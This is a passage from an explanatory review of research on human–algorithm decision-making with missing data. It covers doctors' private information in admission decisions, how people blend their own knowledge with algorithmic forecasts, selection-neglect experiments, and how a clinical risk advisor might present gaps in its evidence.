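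In the same simulation, their method came closer than its rivals to the model that full information would have produced. Adding data from earlier rounds of lending made almost no difference to ordinary retraining, because those rounds had left out the same kinds of people. Closeness to the full-information model may matter less than it seems, though, because setting the parameter 50% too high or too low changed the distance considerably but left the prediction error at 0.336. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real lender's decisions.

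### Finding out whether people know something the advisor doesn't

A doctor who has seen a patient may know something useful that an advisor doesn't, yet still make worse decisions overall, perhaps because the doctor is poor at reading ECGs. Comparing their accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the doctor has useful information that the advisor lacks.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that does. They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit, and their decisions could be compared with a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. A decision counted as correct if the doctor admitted a patient who went on to have a bad outcome, or sent home one who didn't. Bad outcomes were urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or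 a return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The rule that reached 79%, compared with the doctors' 55%, would send home more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome. A fairer comparison is admitting everyone with a score above 1, which was slightly more accurate than the doctors and caught nearly as many bad outcomes.

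The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. A swap changes the number of mistakes only if the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and just one had a bad outcome. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, swaps would be as likely to remove mistakes as to add them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps added mistakes and 2 removed them. If both were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion tries.

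So the doctors were using something that the score lacked, perhaps whether a patient takes blood thinners. The result doesn't show that this knowledge was worth much, since only 44 of the 1,000 pairs could reveal it. It also doesn't show that a model with the full medical record would lack it.

A more serious concern is that admission can affect the outcome. Urgent treatment in hospital counts as a bad outcome, and a patient at home can't receive it without coming back. If two patients were equally ill, and the admitted one was treated urgently while the one at home recovered unaided, the doctors would wrongly appear to have known which was sicker. Specialists rather than emergency doctors usually decided on the treatment, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

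A hospital can run the same test on its own advisor by pairing patients with the same predicted risk and swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the swaps add and remove mistakes about equally often, the test gives no evidence that doctors' departures from the advice are more than noise. But the test could miss real expertise if the sample is small, and it requires outcomes for both patients in each pair. For chest pain, the hospital would need to use an outcome recorded for everyone or results from a random follow-up.

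### Using what people know

Even people with valuable private information often combine it badly with advice. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm much the same weight whether or not they had private information. This raised their error by between 20% and 61%.

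Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products. A manager forecasts 140 for the first, knowing that a promotion will add 40, and guesses 120 for the second without any extra information. Averaging the manager's forecasts with the algorithm's gives 120 and 110, but the best forecasts are 140 and 100. No fixed weighting of the two produces both, so the manager should adjust the algorithm's forecast for the promotion in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

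Telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, and encouraging them to depart from its forecast only because of private information reduced their error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly proposes that developers who want to feed human judgement into a model ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it lacks, rather than ask for their own forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. A forecast from scratch includes mistakes about facts that the algorithm has already handled.

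It also invites double counting. Suppose the average risk is 22.5%, and an advisor gives a chest-pain patient a 40% risk because of an abnormal ECG. A doctor who looks at the same ECG and multiplies the odds by the same factor again would arrive at about 60%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when advice helps or harms someone with private information. One of the two main forces in the model is how much the advice adds to what the person already knows.

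Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found less encouraging evidence about human judgement. People responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and passed the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing beyond the benefit of automating the confident cases. That policy would be risky for the chest-pain advisor, whose confidence is based on tested patients. The models trained by Schubert and colleagues ranked untested patients backwards, so automating a confident "low risk" prediction could be a mistake.

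Reminding people about missing facts may not be enough either. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022), 664 people predicted house prices with help from a model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model lacked three of them, including the number of bathrooms. One group received no reminder of this, another received one at the start, and the third received one at the start and one with every house.

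All three groups beat the model, by an average of about $17,800 per house. The constant reminders led experienced participants to rely more on combining the model's prediction with the missing facts, but neither kind of reminder significantly improved accuracy overall. The single reminder slightly increased error among less experienced participants. It may have made them distrust the model without showing them how to correct it.

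This seems to conflict with the 25% improvement in the demand experiment. But Holstein and colleagues gave everyone 12 practice houses with the true prices, and people without reminders had already learned to use bathrooms and building quality. They also had only eight facts to look through. Reminders might help more where a record has hundreds of entries and feedback is slow, as in medicine. The study also displayed the missing facts as numbers in a table, which are much easier to assess than how ill someone looks.

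The most lasting solution is to record the private information doctors use. The hospital could add a box for "grey or sweating" that doctors fill in for every patient, before they see the advisor's estimate or decide on a test. If the new entry accounts for the doctors' choices, results become missing at random for an advisor that reads it. Holstein and colleagues caution that making experts spell out their reasons can push them towards criteria that are easier to describe but less reliable. The hospital can check the new entry by repeating the swap test with it included. If doctors still distinguish between patients whose records now look identical, the box hasn't captured everything they use.

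### Whether people correct for what they aren't shown

An advisor could also leave the correction to its user by giving an estimate and mentioning that some evidence is missing. This works only if people adjust for evidence they can't see.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this with a game. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

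In one round, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two more numbers were hidden. Under the rule, both had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. The average answer was 119, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for simply averaging the visible numbers. Average neglect was about 0.5 higher in the game than in the control condition, though many people either corrected fully or not at all. Practice rounds with feedback didn't help.

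Most participants could do the necessary arithmetic, since almost 80% gave the right answer when asked directly for the average of numbers drawn from above or below 100. The main problem seems to have been that they didn't think of the hidden numbers. A one-line hint to pay attention to the draws that weren't shown cut median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10, and mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Making the visible numbers simpler or fewer also reduced neglect, even though the hidden ones were no easier to work out.

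López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied what participants knew about the rule for which balls they were shown from a virtual urn. Each participant's urn was equally likely to be 10%, 40% or 60% red. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed every red ball but only a tenth of the blue ones, so a 40% red urn would typically look almost 90% red. Each group had 62 people.

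| What participants knew | How often they guessed 60% red |
| --- | --- |
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Neither | 56.6% |

The correct frequency was about 33%, so people who knew the rule showed little or no neglect on average. A general warning barely helped. People in all three groups became more confident over the rounds, including those who kept seeing far more red than any of the possible urns could plausibly produce.

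The two experiments had different results on whether knowing the rule is enough. The most likely reason is that Enke's task was harder. López-Pérez and colleagues asked people to choose among three answers, while Enke's participants had to calculate an average and usually worked on two problems at once. The situation of a doctor in an emergency department is probably closer to that of Enke's participants.

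### How an advisor should present its gaps

These results suggest that a warning like "data may be incomplete" is close to useless. A better message would include who is missing, why, and how their absence affects the estimate. For the chest-pain advisor, it might read: "Doctors tested 400 of 1,000 patients, mostly those who looked ill, and 30% had heart disease. In a random follow-up of the others, 10% did. The estimate for all patients is 18%." The advisor does the arithmetic, so the reader doesn't have to remember to account for the untested patients. If the hospital has no follow-up sample, the message should give a range and the assumption behind it.

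The message should appear next to the estimate whenever someone makes a decision, since a single reminder during training didn't help in the house-price study. However, people might learn to ignore a message that appears for every case. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) developed a way to show extra information only when it is likely to improve a decision. In two user studies, this sometimes led to better decisions than letting people choose when to see the information, but the advantage varied between tasks. Their method could in principle be used to choose when to show a warning about missing evidence, though they didn't test this.

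None of these experiments tested whether professionals make better decisions when a real advisor describes the gaps in its evidence. Enke's experiments and those of López-Pérez and colleagues used abstract games whose rules the researchers knew exactly. A hospital seldom knows the rule its doctors follow so well, and a description such as "mostly those who looked ill" may work no better than the general warning in the urn experiment. A detailed message could also make people distrust the advisor where its evidence is good.

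A hospital could test the full message by randomly assigning doctors to see the estimate alone, the estimate with a general warning, or the full message. The cases should come from the random follow-up sample, where the true results are known even for patients whom doctors had sent home. Some should be cases where the missing evidence makes little difference, to check that the message doesn't lead doctors to reject good advice.
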